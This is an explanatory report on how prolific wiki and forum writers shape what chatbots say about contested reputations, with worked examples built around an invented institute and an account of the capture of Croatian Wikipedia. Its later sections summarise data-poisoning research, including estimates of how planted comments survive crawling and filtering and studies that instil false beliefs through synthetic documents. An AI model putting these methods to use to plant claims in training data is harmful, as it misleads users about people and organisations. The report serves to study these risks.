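# How a few prolific writers shape what language models say about contested reputations

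## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of text, much of it from the open web. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them, and people now ask these chatbots about politicians, charities, companies and schools of thought that they might once have looked up in an encyclopedia. On wikis and forums, a small minority of participants writes most of the text. If a few persistent writers supply most of the text about a disputed person or group, how much do they determine what a chatbot tells everyone else?

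Suppose somebody asks a chatbot, "Is the Tellwick Institute respected?" The institute is an invented example, a small research charity with admirers and detractors. The chatbot can answer in two ways. It can use parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training and is stored in its parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It can also use retrieval, in which the software around the model searches the web and adds the pages it finds to the model's input before the model writes its answer. Language models "learn from, and now also retrieve from, the open web", as *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts it. The two methods can give different answers, and *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle for teaching the public about AI, includes this point on one of its cards.

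In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave commercial chatbots five-option questions about stories the BBC had published that day. The chatbots they compared with and without web search got 89–97% right with it and 51–61% without it. Guessing would give 20%, so the models did fairly well even on events that happened after their training, no doubt partly by ruling out implausible options. Over 70% of the errors chatbots made with search on came from fetching the wrong page or missing the relevant one. So a writer could shape the answer about Tellwick through a single page that search engines rank highly, even if no developer ever trained a model on it.

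### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "The Tellwick Institute is widely", a model might give 30% to "respected", 10% to "criticised" and the rest to thousands of other tokens. The chatbot picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. For a longer continuation y, made of tokens y₁ to yₙ and following a text x, the probabilities multiply:

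P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Training sets these probabilities in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. Developers first collect text, filter it and remove duplicates. In the next stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token over an enormous body of text, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. Nobody labels the sentences true or false, and a sentence that calls Tellwick respected makes "respected" slightly more probable, whoever wrote it. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) warned that such methods are poorly placed to separate correct from incorrect information. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) describes the result as compression, with facts, grammar and common associations stored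 together in the weights. The model therefore has no separate record about Tellwick that someone could correct.

After pretraining comes post-training, in which developers train the model further on examples of good answers and reward outputs that people prefer, until it behaves as an assistant. Post-training can change how the model answers a question about someone's reputation without changing the associations it learned in pretraining. For example, a model could lean strongly towards "respected" after pretraining but learn in post-training to reply that opinions differ. Finally, developers build the model into the product that people use, which has a chat window, content filters and often web access.

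### What counts as a model's belief

A single answer is weak evidence of what a model believes. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, rewording each question without changing its meaning. Up to 47% of the sets of rewordings produced conflicting answers, even with the randomness in the models' output switched off. In this report, a model belief is therefore what a model consistently asserts, or rates as more probable, across differently worded questions. The term describes behaviour and implies nothing about inner experience.

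Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this idea into a test. They put 16 questions to each model about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting which condition of a social science experiment would score higher. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then supposed that one number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lay behind all the answers about a case. For a yes-or-no decision j, their equation is

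logit Pr(yes to j) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). The term αⱼ captures how readily that question draws a yes, and βⱼ how sharply the answer depends on the belief. If a model has no stable belief, a z estimated from some of its answers will fail to predict the rest.

For the most capable models, the estimated belief predicted decisions well, ranking cases correctly about 80–95% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Asking the best models directly for a probability recovered over 90% of that predictive power without requiring 16 prompts per question. Weaker models were less consistent, and often had a higher confidence threshold for saying yes when the same decision was framed as a bet. In two models that Smolin and Wilder examined more closely, about half of the variation in stated probabilities for a given case depended on the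 reasoning the model wrote before answering. Asking several times would therefore give a more reliable measure of a model's belief about Tellwick.

None of these cases concerned a reputation. But the estimate of z uses only the model's own answers, not the correct answer, so the method should also apply to questions such as whether most researchers in a field think well of an institute.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, use a stricter standard, which they call belief depth. A deeply held claim shows up in tasks that touch on it only indirectly, survives challenge, and resembles true statements in the model's internal activity. They trained a model on 40,000 machine-written documents that all took some false claim for granted, for instance that bakers bake cakes at 450 °F. The trained models often met the standard. They applied the false claim in practical tasks,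 such as writing code for a smart oven, and mostly kept to it through a debate with a second model. When the researchers only stated the claim in the model's instructions, the model used it but often gave it up under pressure. Training was less effective for absurd claims. A model trained on a false law of gravity applied that law in physics problems, yet still identified it as a mistake when asked to criticise a text. A claim about a little-known charity, by contrast, contradicts little that the model has learned elsewhere, so it is probably among the easier things to instil.

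### Three ways to measure it

The most natural method is to let the model write freely and then grade the text. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, without mentioning opinions. In a fresh conversation, they then showed each model its own description and asked it to rate how favourably the text portrayed the person, on a five-point scale. They chose this indirect design because models answer direct opinion questionnaires inconsistently and few users question chatbots that way. The drawback is that each score depends on both how a model writes and how it grades.

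Forced choices are quicker. The researcher offers fixed options, such as "respected" and "not respected", and counts the answers, which makes results easy to compare. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cautions that this format can introduce artefacts such as a tendency to agree, and adds open questions for that reason. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) reviews research which found that models favour certain option letters whatever the options say, and that the option with the highest first-token probability frequently differs from the answer the model writes out. These effects are hard to correct for because researchers disagree about the direction of the bias. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites one group that found models' choices became more random after correction for the order and labels of the options, and another that found cultural leanings grew stronger once models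 could answer freely. Format affects even answers about plain facts. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options from a day's questions, accuracy fell by 16–17% on average.

The remaining method skips the written answer and compares the probabilities of two completions. After "Among researchers, the Tellwick Institute is", does the model give more probability to "widely respected" or to "widely seen as unreliable"? Every extra token multiplies the total by a number below one, so longer phrases lose automatically. To compensate, researchers average over the n tokens:

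score(y) = (1/n) · log P(y | x)

This works on a model fresh from pretraining, which may not follow instructions. But it requires access to the probabilities, which companies often withhold. *GYROval* also cites a comparison across ten models in which a score of this kind was the most robust, though earlier work had favoured free answers. Free answers have a clear advantage for studying reputations because they are what users read. A shift that appears in both the free answers and the probabilities is more convincing than a shift in only one of them.

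### Facts, framing and verdicts

Suppose a determined critic or admirer of Tellwick starts writing about it online. This writer can change what language models say about checkable facts, among other things. For example, the writer might claim that Tellwick lost its charity registration in 2021, which readers can check in a public register.

Framing is the choice of which facts to include, emphasize and connect, separate from whether each fact is true. If Tellwick had once withdrawn a flawed report and two parliamentary committees had cited its work, an article could spend four paragraphs on the withdrawal and half a sentence on the committees, or the reverse, without saying anything false. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* gives a real example from the Russia–Ukraine war. Russian media emphasize who controls territory in fact, while Ukrainian media emphasize who holds it under international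 law. A chatbot could adopt either emphasis without making a factual error.

The writer's opening line might also give an overall verdict on Tellwick, such as "a discredited pressure group" or "a leading authority". This line answers the user's question most directly, but a fact-checker who confirmed every date and figure in the article would leave it unchanged.

Verdicts on a contested reputation are especially hard to assess. A reputation is contested when informed sources disagree about the facts or about how to judge them. Suzgun and colleagues could score their chatbots because a BBC article contained each answer, but no article contains the answer to "Is Tellwick respected?" The question is partly about other people's opinions, and it doesn't specify whose. In principle a survey of the field could settle it, but hardly anyone surveys a field about one small charity. The written record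 is used instead, and if three people wrote most of it, it mostly reflects their impressions of what everybody thinks.

Researchers mostly avoid this problem by comparing answers. Buyl and colleagues assume no neutral position and ask only whether one model portrays a person more favourably than another does. The same comparison can be made between a model's answers before and after training on particular documents. These comparisons show the direction of a difference, but not whether either answer is right. A narrower check is whether an answer describes the state of opinion correctly. Where informed people plainly disagree, an answer that presents either side as settled fails that check.

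### What must hold for the worry to be justified

A few prolific writers can shape what a language model says about a contested reputation only if few people write about the subject, their text reaches the model through training or retrieval, and that text changes what the model says.

Each can fail separately. A relatively small number of people write most of Wikipedia, as Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) note in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, and developers rely heavily on Wikipedia for training data. Yet a particular article may have a hundred active editors. A developer's filters may exclude a forum thread by one prolific author. Text that passes the filters may still have little influence compared with newspaper coverage, or post-training may reduce its effect.

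Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced much of this path for governments. In CulturaX, an open training collection, they matched 3.1 million Chinese-language documents to media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. These made up 1.64% of the Chinese text, but the share reached 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. They then further pretrained an open model on such media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to Chinese prompts were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The evidence from commercial chatbots is less direct. They found that these chatbots answer more favourably about China in Chinese than in English, which fits their account but could also have other causes.

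None of this proves the case for individuals, because a state that directs thousands of outlets is very different from one person with a wiki account. The jump from 1.64% to 24% is still instructive. Someone who writes a tiny fraction of the web can write a large fraction of the text about one institute, and a writer's share of the text on a topic is probably what matters when a user asks about that topic.

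Even if all three links hold, there may be nothing wrong. A prolific minority author is one of the few participants who write a large share of the text on a topic, whatever their motive or accuracy. The person who has written most about Tellwick might be a retired auditor who has read every set of its accounts. A model that depends on the auditor would then give better answers than one that depends on fifty passing commenters. Often one person dominates a subject because nobody else made the effort to write about it. Measured influence is therefore evidence only that the model depends on the writer. To show bias, a critic has to compare the text with the evidence about Tellwick, and to show bad faith, the critic needs evidence about the writer's conduct, such as an undisclosed payment. Dependence is still a risk when the writer is careful and honest, because if the auditor misreads one balance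 sheet, the chatbot may have no other source to set against the mistake.

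## How a few writers come to control a public account

A careful auditor who writes most of what exists about one charity may not be unusual. On Wikipedia, most people who edit do so only once. For *Teams Without Teams*, Baillie-Dawe, Bothorel and Jullien (2026) collected the revisions of 52,437 articles in English Wikipedia's medicine project, a group of volunteers who look after health topics. After removing automated accounts, they had 10.4 million edits by nearly two million editors. About two thirds of the editors had made a single edit, and over 90% had made five or fewer. Even if everyone in the two-to-five group had made five, the editors with five or fewer would account for less than half the total, so fewer than one editor in ten made most of the edits.

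Researchers usually summarise this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone contributes equally and close to 1 when one person contributes nearly everything. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports it monthly for English Wikipedia from 2001 to 2025, excluding known bots and people who edited without an account. For edits to articles, the coefficient peaked at about 0.94 in 2002 and has stayed near 0.8 since 2005. The share of edits made by the most active 1% of editors has grown.

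The pattern is old and not limited to English. In *Early Onset of Structural Inequality in the Formation of Collaborative Knowledge, Wikipedia*, Yun, Lee and Jeong (2016) studied 863 encyclopedias, dictionaries, travel guides and other projects of the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, reached about 0.8 on average once a project had received 10,000 edits, and people who edited heavily early on tended to stay dominant. In *Intellectual interchanges in the history of the massive online open-editing encyclopedia, Wikipedia* (2015), the same three physicists had found that English articles fall into two groups, one with roughly nine editors for every ten edits and another with about five, because a few enthusiasts keep coming back.

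Forums show a similar pattern. Machado, Pacheco and colleagues (2025), in *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities*, examined comments on Reddit, a site made up of topic forums. In 2021, 20% of users wrote 84% of a month's comments, and about half of users commented only once that month. Some accounts posted around ten million comments in a month, so bots inflate the counts for the most active accounts. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025) found similar inequality in the comment sections of news sites, and attributed it more to a few hyperactive commenters than to low activity among everyone else.

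Machado and colleagues also found that activity was more unequal in larger subreddits. In small ones it might take 40% of the users to produce 60% of the comments, and in large ones 20% or fewer. But for influence over one subject, the number of people matters more than the percentage. Twenty percent of a forum with 100,000 commenters is 20,000 people, none of whom is likely to dominate alone, while 40% of a forum with ten is four people. So the worry about prolific writers applies mainly to small subjects, which include most charities, researchers and schools of thought.

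Measurements by topic are rarer. Spek, Postma and van den Herik (2006) studied 40 categories of the Dutch Wikipedia when it was still young. In an average category, the most active fifth of authors made 67% of the edits, and the most active author made 17.4%. The top author's share was 29.6% in philosophy and 38.1% in articles on Russian political parties.

### The effective number of authors

A Gini coefficient doesn't tell a reader how many voices stand behind an article. Five people who write equal amounts have a Gini of 0, and so do five thousand. For reputations, a more useful figure is the effective number of authors:

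N = 1 / Σs²

Here s is an author's share of the text, and the sum runs over all authors. Σs² is the probability that two words picked independently at random come from the same author. If k authors write equal amounts, each share is 1/k and N equals k.

Suppose one writer wrote 60% of the article on the invented Tellwick Institute and four others wrote 10% each. Then Σs² = 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40, and N = 2.5. The page history lists five authors, but authorship is as concentrated as if 2.5 people had written equal shares. Ecologists use the same formula, called the inverse Simpson index, to measure species diversity. *Editorial Trajectories in Wikipedia Reflect Underlying Hyperlink Structure* (2026) applies it to the range of subjects each Wikipedia editor covers, and finds that very active editors include both narrow specialists and people who edit articles on almost any subject.

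The largest share alone limits N, because Σs² can't be smaller than that share squared. In the Dutch articles on Russian political parties, one author has a 38.1% share, so N can't exceed 1/0.381², or about 6.9, however many other people took part.

That last calculation treats edits as if they were text, which is only roughly right. Anand, Arazy and colleagues (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Competitive Editing in Wikipedia*, traced who had contributed the content of 864 articles that 219,811 people had edited over a decade. Contributors who typically added large passages ended up with less of the article than those who typically made small edits, apparently because the small edits gradually reworked the large ones. A person who regularly makes small edits may therefore shape an article more than someone who once added a long passage.

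One person can also run several accounts. If Tellwick's main writer secretly ran two of the four smaller accounts, the true shares would be 80%, 10% and 10%, and N would fall from 2.5 to about 1.5. The formula also gives every word equal weight, although an article's opening sentence surely affects a reputation more than a sentence in its ninth section.

### How persistence becomes control

Suppose an admirer of Tellwick checks its Wikipedia article every morning, and a critic checks it twice a year. The critic adds a paragraph about the report that Tellwick withdrew. The admirer reverts the edit, restoring the earlier version. The critic can put the paragraph back, argue for it on the talk page where editors discuss the article, or give up. Few editors ever come back, so many critics presumably give up, and the admirer's version stays even though the admirer hasn't persuaded anyone.

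This behavior is not necessarily abuse, since somebody has to watch the article and revert vandalism. Anand and colleagues cite a study of one article in which about two thirds of the patterns of collaboration consisted of defending existing content against change. They suggest that people come to feel they own what they have worked on. Wikipedia's policy says that nobody, however skilled or respected, may act as the owner of a page. A fair way to tell maintenance from ownership is to see whether the admirer ever accepts a well-sourced paragraph that makes Tellwick look bad.

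*Global Patterns of Knowledge* (2025) compared editing histories in over 150 language editions and found that a small group dominated each genre it examined. More active editors were more likely to have their edits reverted in articles about conspiracy theories and other controversial subjects, but less likely in articles about cooking and science. Persistent editors on controversial subjects probably encounter other persistent editors, which is some protection against any one of them. An article about a small charity may attract only one such editor, and would then lack that protection.

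Stamina also helps on talk pages, where editors are supposed to reach consensus through argument. A person who can write two thousand words every evening and cite the right policy has a large advantage over a newcomer. Searching the rules for a pretext to delete an unwelcome fact is abuse, but in a single exchange it can look identical to helpfully explaining a rule to a newcomer. Few people now help to shape the rules. Reeves and colleagues found that at the peak about 7% of active editors took part in discussions of policy and project pages. By June 2025, the share was 0.8%.

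Perhaps the most powerful decision is which sources to allow. Wikipedia articles must rest on published sources, so whoever excludes a source excludes much of what only that source reported. To avoid repeating the same arguments, editors keep a shared list that rates frequently discussed publications, with labels such as "generally unreliable". They can also blacklist a source. *What did Elon change?* (2025) used the list to assess Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Elon Musk's chatbot Grok. By Wikipedia's ratings, 85.5% of Grokipedia's entries on controversial topics cited at least one generally unreliable source, and 21.7% cited a blacklisted one. On Wikipedia, an editor could challenge any of those citations by pointing to the list.

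Rating sources is ordinary and necessary work, but a rating also affects articles that nobody considered during the discussion. If the only two magazines that praised Tellwick have poor ratings, the praise disappears from its article while the criticism stays. An editor who argues for the low rating and then cites it when editing the Tellwick page has influenced the article twice. Such disputes, including the one over Wikipedia's article on the online forum LessWrong, are hard to settle because each step may follow the rules.

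Circular sourcing lets an editor get round the requirement for sources. An editor writes, without a source, that Tellwick is "widely discredited". A journalist in a hurry reads the article and calls Tellwick "the widely discredited institute" in a newspaper. The editor then adds the newspaper as the source. Or the editor might talk to the journalist as an expert on Tellwick and later cite the resulting story. Readers see an encyclopedia and a newspaper that agree, but the claim in both came from one person. This can happen innocently, if a second editor finds the newspaper story and adds it in good faith. It is abuse when the editor who made the original claim cites the story knowing where the newspaper got it. The newspaper's sentence should count towards that editor's share when calculating the effective number of authors.

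### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian-language Wikipedia and slanted it towards the views of the Croatian far right. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) reconstructs how this happened from interviews with 15 people, including editors of the Croatian and Serbian editions and volunteers who watch over many editions.

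The edition's founders gradually left between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators took over. One of them became practically the only active bureaucrat, Wikipedia's name for a user who can appoint and remove administrators. Another administrator built a personal following, set up private chats on Discord and Telegram, and installed friends as administrators. He also installed two checkusers, who can see the internet addresses behind accounts and are supposed to catch people who run several. According to one interviewee, one of the checkusers later fabricated data to support a claim of innocence.

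The group now held the posts with the power to stop it. Its members used sockpuppets, accounts that pose as separate people, to rig administrator elections. The edition had no written policy on blocking, so administrators could lock critics out largely as they liked. One interviewee recalled an administrator blocking an editor for "hate speech" after the editor pointed out the site's far-right bias. Another found that administrators kept deleting edits on LGBT subjects over supposed faults of language or style. The group settled its positions in private and then presented them to everyone else as agreed. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* quotes the Wikimedia Foundation's later finding that the members were apparently "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies".

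The results appeared in articles such as the one on Jasenovac, a Second World War camp run by the Ustasha, the fascist regime that ruled Croatia at the time. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave known deniers' much lower victim counts the same weight as historians' counts. The Croatian edition averaged about 180 active editors a month, and readers visited it from some four million devices.

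Editors had complained about the Croatian Wikipedia since about 2007, and the press had covered the problem since 2010. Smallbones (2021) reported the outcome in *Croatian Wikipedia*, an article for *The Signpost*, Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper. In November 2020, volunteers in a discussion open to editors from other projects banned the leading administrator from all Wikimedia sites. One participant said the administrator had an "army of socks", meaning extra accounts under other names. Other members of the group also lost their powers. In June 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation published a report by an outside expert, who recommended that the Croatian edition choose its administrators jointly with its sister editions and consider merging with them. The expert also warned that the banned administrators might try to return under new names. A Foundation official conceded that the Foundation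 had not adequately understood some of the risks.

Recovery has been slow. Disaffected editors came back and began rewriting articles, and one told Kharazian and colleagues that "you can actually work now" on the site. But in October 2022 the site's blocking policy was still only a proposal.

### Why the sister editions resisted

Speakers of Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian can understand one another, but each language has its own Wikipedia, and there is also an older Serbo-Croatian edition. In its report, the Foundation attributed the capture of the Croatian edition to this split, which let editors sort themselves by political view. Kharazian and colleagues find that explanation incomplete, because the Serbian and Bosnian editions came from the same split and were not captured.

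In their account, the Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions were less attractive targets, because the Bosnian edition had fewer readers and the Serbo-Croatian edition drew people who were tired of nationalist quarrels. The Serbian edition was as attractive as the Croatian one, but it had shared out power early. A founder recalled making anyone who stayed for a month an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two a bureaucrat. This brought in many people with different politics. Another editor described the split between liberals and right-wingers as "really like 50-50", so neither side could take over. The Serbian edition also had written rules for removing administrators, and it limited voting in elections to people with enough recent edits and an active account at least three months old. An official local association, Wikimedia Serbia, brought further outside attention.

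The explanation is plausible, but it rests on 15 interviews and a comparison of essentially two editions, which differ in several ways. The Serbian edition also had far more active editors, about 318 a month. Its record became less reassuring in April 2026, when the Foundation banned six of its editors. The Foundation gave no public explanation, but The Signpost (2026) said a controversy over coordinated nationalist editing had likely influenced the decision.

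### Other takeovers and disputed bans

Editors have described similar arrangements elsewhere. Kharazian and colleagues report that editors on the Azerbaijani edition complained of abusive blocks, sockpuppets, decisions made in WhatsApp and Facebook groups, and revisionist articles on the Armenian genocide. The complaint led to one administrator's removal in 2019, though a volunteer official acknowledged that the problems went deeper. The Japanese, Chechen and Hindi editions have faced comparable complaints.

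The Chinese edition is harder to judge. In September 2021 the Foundation banned seven prolific users from mainland China, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021). The Foundation accused their group of canvassing in elections, among other things. The group replied that the users had no chance to answer before the ban, and that the Foundation had ignored their accusers' political sympathies and possible conflicts of interest. Since the Foundation doesn't usually publish its evaluation of such cases, outsiders can't easily tell whether it stopped a takeover or took sides in a political quarrel.

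### What prolific editors contribute

Most prolific editors are nothing like the Croatian group, and Wikipedia would be much worse without them. *Princ-wiki-a Mathematica* (2024) reports that English Wikipedia has around 27,000 articles on mathematics, but that in 2023 only about 150 people took part in the discussion board where editors coordinate work on them. Reeves and colleagues worry less about core editors dominating than about what would happen if those editors left or burned out.

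Wikipedia also allows editors to hold strong opinions. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) warns researchers not to treat an editor's point of view as a breach of the neutrality policy, which applies to what the article says. It cites evidence that articles become more moderate as they receive more edits. Slanted articles attract opponents, the most biased contributors drop out, and others tone down their contributions. Politically mixed groups of editors also produce better articles than like-minded groups, on scientific and social subjects as well as political ones.

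This is good evidence about articles that many people edit, but the mechanism works only when there are opponents who are free to edit. In Croatia the administrators blocked them, and a page about a small institute may never attract any.

### Wikipedia's own checks

English Wikipedia requires editors to immediately remove contentious claims about living people if the sourcing is poor. That rule doesn't normally cover organisations, so it would protect Tellwick's director better than Tellwick. A separate guideline strongly discourages people from editing articles about themselves, their employers or their close associates, and paid editors must disclose who pays them. Most accounts are pseudonymous, so the guideline and the disclosure rule both depend heavily on editors being honest or on somebody noticing a pattern in their edits.

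If an editor keeps causing trouble on one subject, the community can impose a topic ban, which bars the editor from that subject but not from the rest of the encyclopedia. The last resort is the Arbitration Committee, a panel that editors elect. It rules on conduct and generally doesn't settle disputes over content. It therefore has little basis for acting against a polite editor who cites good sources but always chooses the unflattering ones.

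These remedies can apply to well-known people. Wikipedia's community banned Larry Sanger, the site's co-founder, for canvassing, which means recruiting sympathisers to sway a discussion. In 404 Media's *Wikipedia cofounder Larry Sanger banned from site for canvassing*, one volunteer complained that he had tried to build a conservative pressure group and rewrite policies to suit it. Another volunteer had warned him about similar behaviour two months earlier.

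Some checks have drawbacks. On disputed articles, administrators often restrict editing to experienced accounts, which keeps out vandals but also leaves the page to the editors who were already there. Anand and colleagues' model predicts that rules against domination help up to a point, but drive contributors away when they become too burdensome. That would leave fewer people to do the checking.

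The checks work worst on articles that few editors watch. A volunteer who fights climate misinformation told Kharazian and colleagues that Wikipedia's defences are good but need many editors, which less visible articles lack even in English. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) describes two hoaxes that lasted for years. An article about an invented war, the "Bicholim conflict", survived from 2007 to 2012, and one about an invented Aboriginal deity, "Jar'Edo Wens", from 2006 to 2015, although anyone who looked for a reliable source on either would have found none.

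## How wiki and forum text reaches training data

A hoax that stays on Wikipedia for nine years ends up in many of the copies made to train language models, and so does a slanted paragraph that nobody challenges. But developers discard most of the text they collect before training, and their methods for choosing what to keep treat wikis and forums very differently.

Suppose a critic of the Tellwick Institute has added a paragraph about the institute's withdrawn report to its Wikipedia article, argued at length on the article's talk page for keeping that paragraph, and made the same point in a comment under a blog post. Each of these texts must get through crawling, text extraction, quality filtering, deduplication and mixing to reach a model. The best evidence on these steps comes from the few developers who publish their data. One is the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger,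 Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how the non-profit built the model of that name.

### Copying the pages

Most training text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly downloads a large part of the web and publishes the copies. Those copies include the critic's blog comment if Common Crawl visits the page and the site doesn't block its crawler.

The Wikimedia Foundation publishes complete copies of its wikis, called dumps, and many developers download these instead of crawling Wikipedia. Ettinger and colleagues used Wikipedia text from March 2023, although their dataset includes web pages from as late as the end of 2024. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed text, used dumps from March 2025 and kept only the latest version of each page. A dump used this way records each article as it stood on one day. If Tellwick's admirer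 always removes the critic's paragraph within an hour, a dump will almost never contain it, even if the critic keeps putting it back. The training copy will probably match the version preferred by whichever editor controls the article on most days.

Developers differ on whether to include talk pages. *The Common Pile v0.1* includes them. Ettinger and colleagues probably left them out, since they used WikiExtractor, which keeps only articles by default. Leaving a talk page out of the dump doesn't guarantee that it stays out of the training data, because a crawler can also collect it as an ordinary web page. Where a collection includes talk pages, an editor who writes two thousand words on them every evening contributes all of those words to the training data, even if none of the arguments changed the article.

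### Extracting the text

A web page's code contains menus, advertisements and cookie notices as well as the text that people read. A program called an extractor is meant to keep the main text and remove the rest. Text from a Wikipedia dump contains no menus, so it needs only a simpler conversion. Comments are harder to extract, because an extractor can easily discard short ones as clutter.

*WCXB* (2026), a benchmark of programs that extract text from web pages, includes 113 forum pages. It uses the F1 score, which is 1 when a program keeps all the wanted text and nothing else. Programs scored from 0.52 to 0.79 on forum pages, while the best program scored 0.86 across all kinds of pages.

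The choice of extractor also affects which pages remain after filtering. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same crawled pages through three popular extractors and then applied the same filters to each output. Only 39% of the pages that survived did so with more than one extractor. On about 27% of the larger websites, a single extractor accounted for at least 60% of the surviving pages. The three extractors are designed to keep different content. For example, jusText looks for blocks of full sentences, while Trafilatura also tries to keep lists, tables and comments. Large open collections have each been built with a different extractor, so a forum could be well represented in one collection and nearly absent from another for reasons unrelated to what its members wrote.

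### Filtering for quality

Developers next apply simple rules to remove pages that are too short, too repetitive, full of symbols or in the wrong language. In Olmo 3, these rules reduced the number of documents from 252.6 billion to 38.8 billion. A classifier, a small program trained on examples of good and bad text, then scores the remaining pages.

*AboutMe* (2024) tested several filters on websites that describe their owners and found that the pages a classifier selects reflect the texts used to train it. Nearly all the filters were more likely to remove organisations' pages than individuals' pages, even on the same topic.

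In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured how two widely used filters affect different kinds of pages. FineWeb-Edu favours pages that a language model would rate as educational. The DCLM filter favours pages that resemble a reference set, made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4 along with answers from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. The table shows what share of the text each kind of page makes up.

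| Kind of page | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge articles, such as Wikipedia's | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Organisations' pages about themselves | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |

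Both filters favour encyclopedia-style articles like the one containing the critic's Wikipedia paragraph, but only the DCLM filter favours text like the blog comment. Before filtering, the collection had slightly more news than comment text. After the DCLM filter, it had about three times as much comment text as news, and organisations' descriptions of themselves had almost vanished. A model trained on that selection would learn about Tellwick more from people who argue about it online, and less from journalists or Tellwick itself, than a model trained on the unfiltered collection. FineWeb-Edu shifts the balance the other way. These are averages over all subjects, and the proportions could be quite different for pages about one institute.

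### How many comments get through

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put a number on the whole path for comments. They were studying data poisoning, which means planting text where developers will train on it in order to change a model's behaviour. They split the chance that a planted comment ends up in the data into three parts:

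P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

The first factor is the chance that a page accepts comments at all. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. For the chance of capture, they replaced existing comments with their own text in saved copies of pages, and the extractor kept 71.9% of these. They then ran the pages through filters from Olmo 3, and 5.5% passed. So

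P(include) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Olmo 3's data pool, which is 0.067%. This comparison overstates the power of comments. The 0.13% figure is for a writer who tries to comment on every page in Common Crawl, which nobody could do, and under a quarter of the pages with comments let people post without an account. The comparison also counts documents instead of words. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the average document in the Wikipedia pool has about 550 tokens, so even this campaign would produce less than a fifth as much text as Wikipedia.

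The estimate has other limits, most of which Graf and colleagues acknowledge. They posted nothing on live websites, where moderators and spam filters might have intervened, and they tested only one developer's filters. Still, theirs is a rare attempt to measure the whole path, and when they trained small models on such text, the models' preferences between rival brands shifted.

The same figures allow a rough calculation for an ordinary commenter. Suppose somebody has posted 10,000 comments, each on a different page that Common Crawl has copied. The 3.4% no longer matters, because these pages evidently accept comments. When Graf and colleagues left the original comments in place, 7.2% of pages passed the filters. That gives

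10,000 × 0.719 × 0.072 ≈ 518

so roughly 500 retained pages would contain one of the comments. This assumes that extractors keep real comments as often as planted ones, that the developer filters pages as Olmo 3's developers did, and that the pages are typical of pages with comments. About 85% of those ran on WordPress, a blogging system, so the figure may be a poor guide to Reddit or to a specialist forum. A retained page may also go unused when the developer later decides how much of each kind of text to include.

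Heavy commenters don't usually spread their comments so evenly. If the same person wrote 100 comments in each of 100 threads, the expected number of surviving comments would still be about 500. But the filters accept or reject whole pages, so the surviving comments would be in about seven threads, with about seventy in each. Whether any of those threads concerned Tellwick would depend largely on luck. If all the threads were on one forum, they would probably be similar enough that most would pass or fail together.

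If 95% of everyone's comments fail to reach the training data, prolific commenters keep the same share of the comments that remain. But commenters as a group lose influence relative to Wikipedia editors, whose text usually comes from database dumps and so avoids most of the obstacles.

### Mirrors, quotations and rewrites

Hundreds of sites reproduce Wikipedia articles, and repeated crawls collect the same page many times. Since a model learns more from text that appears often in its training data, these copies could multiply a writer's influence.

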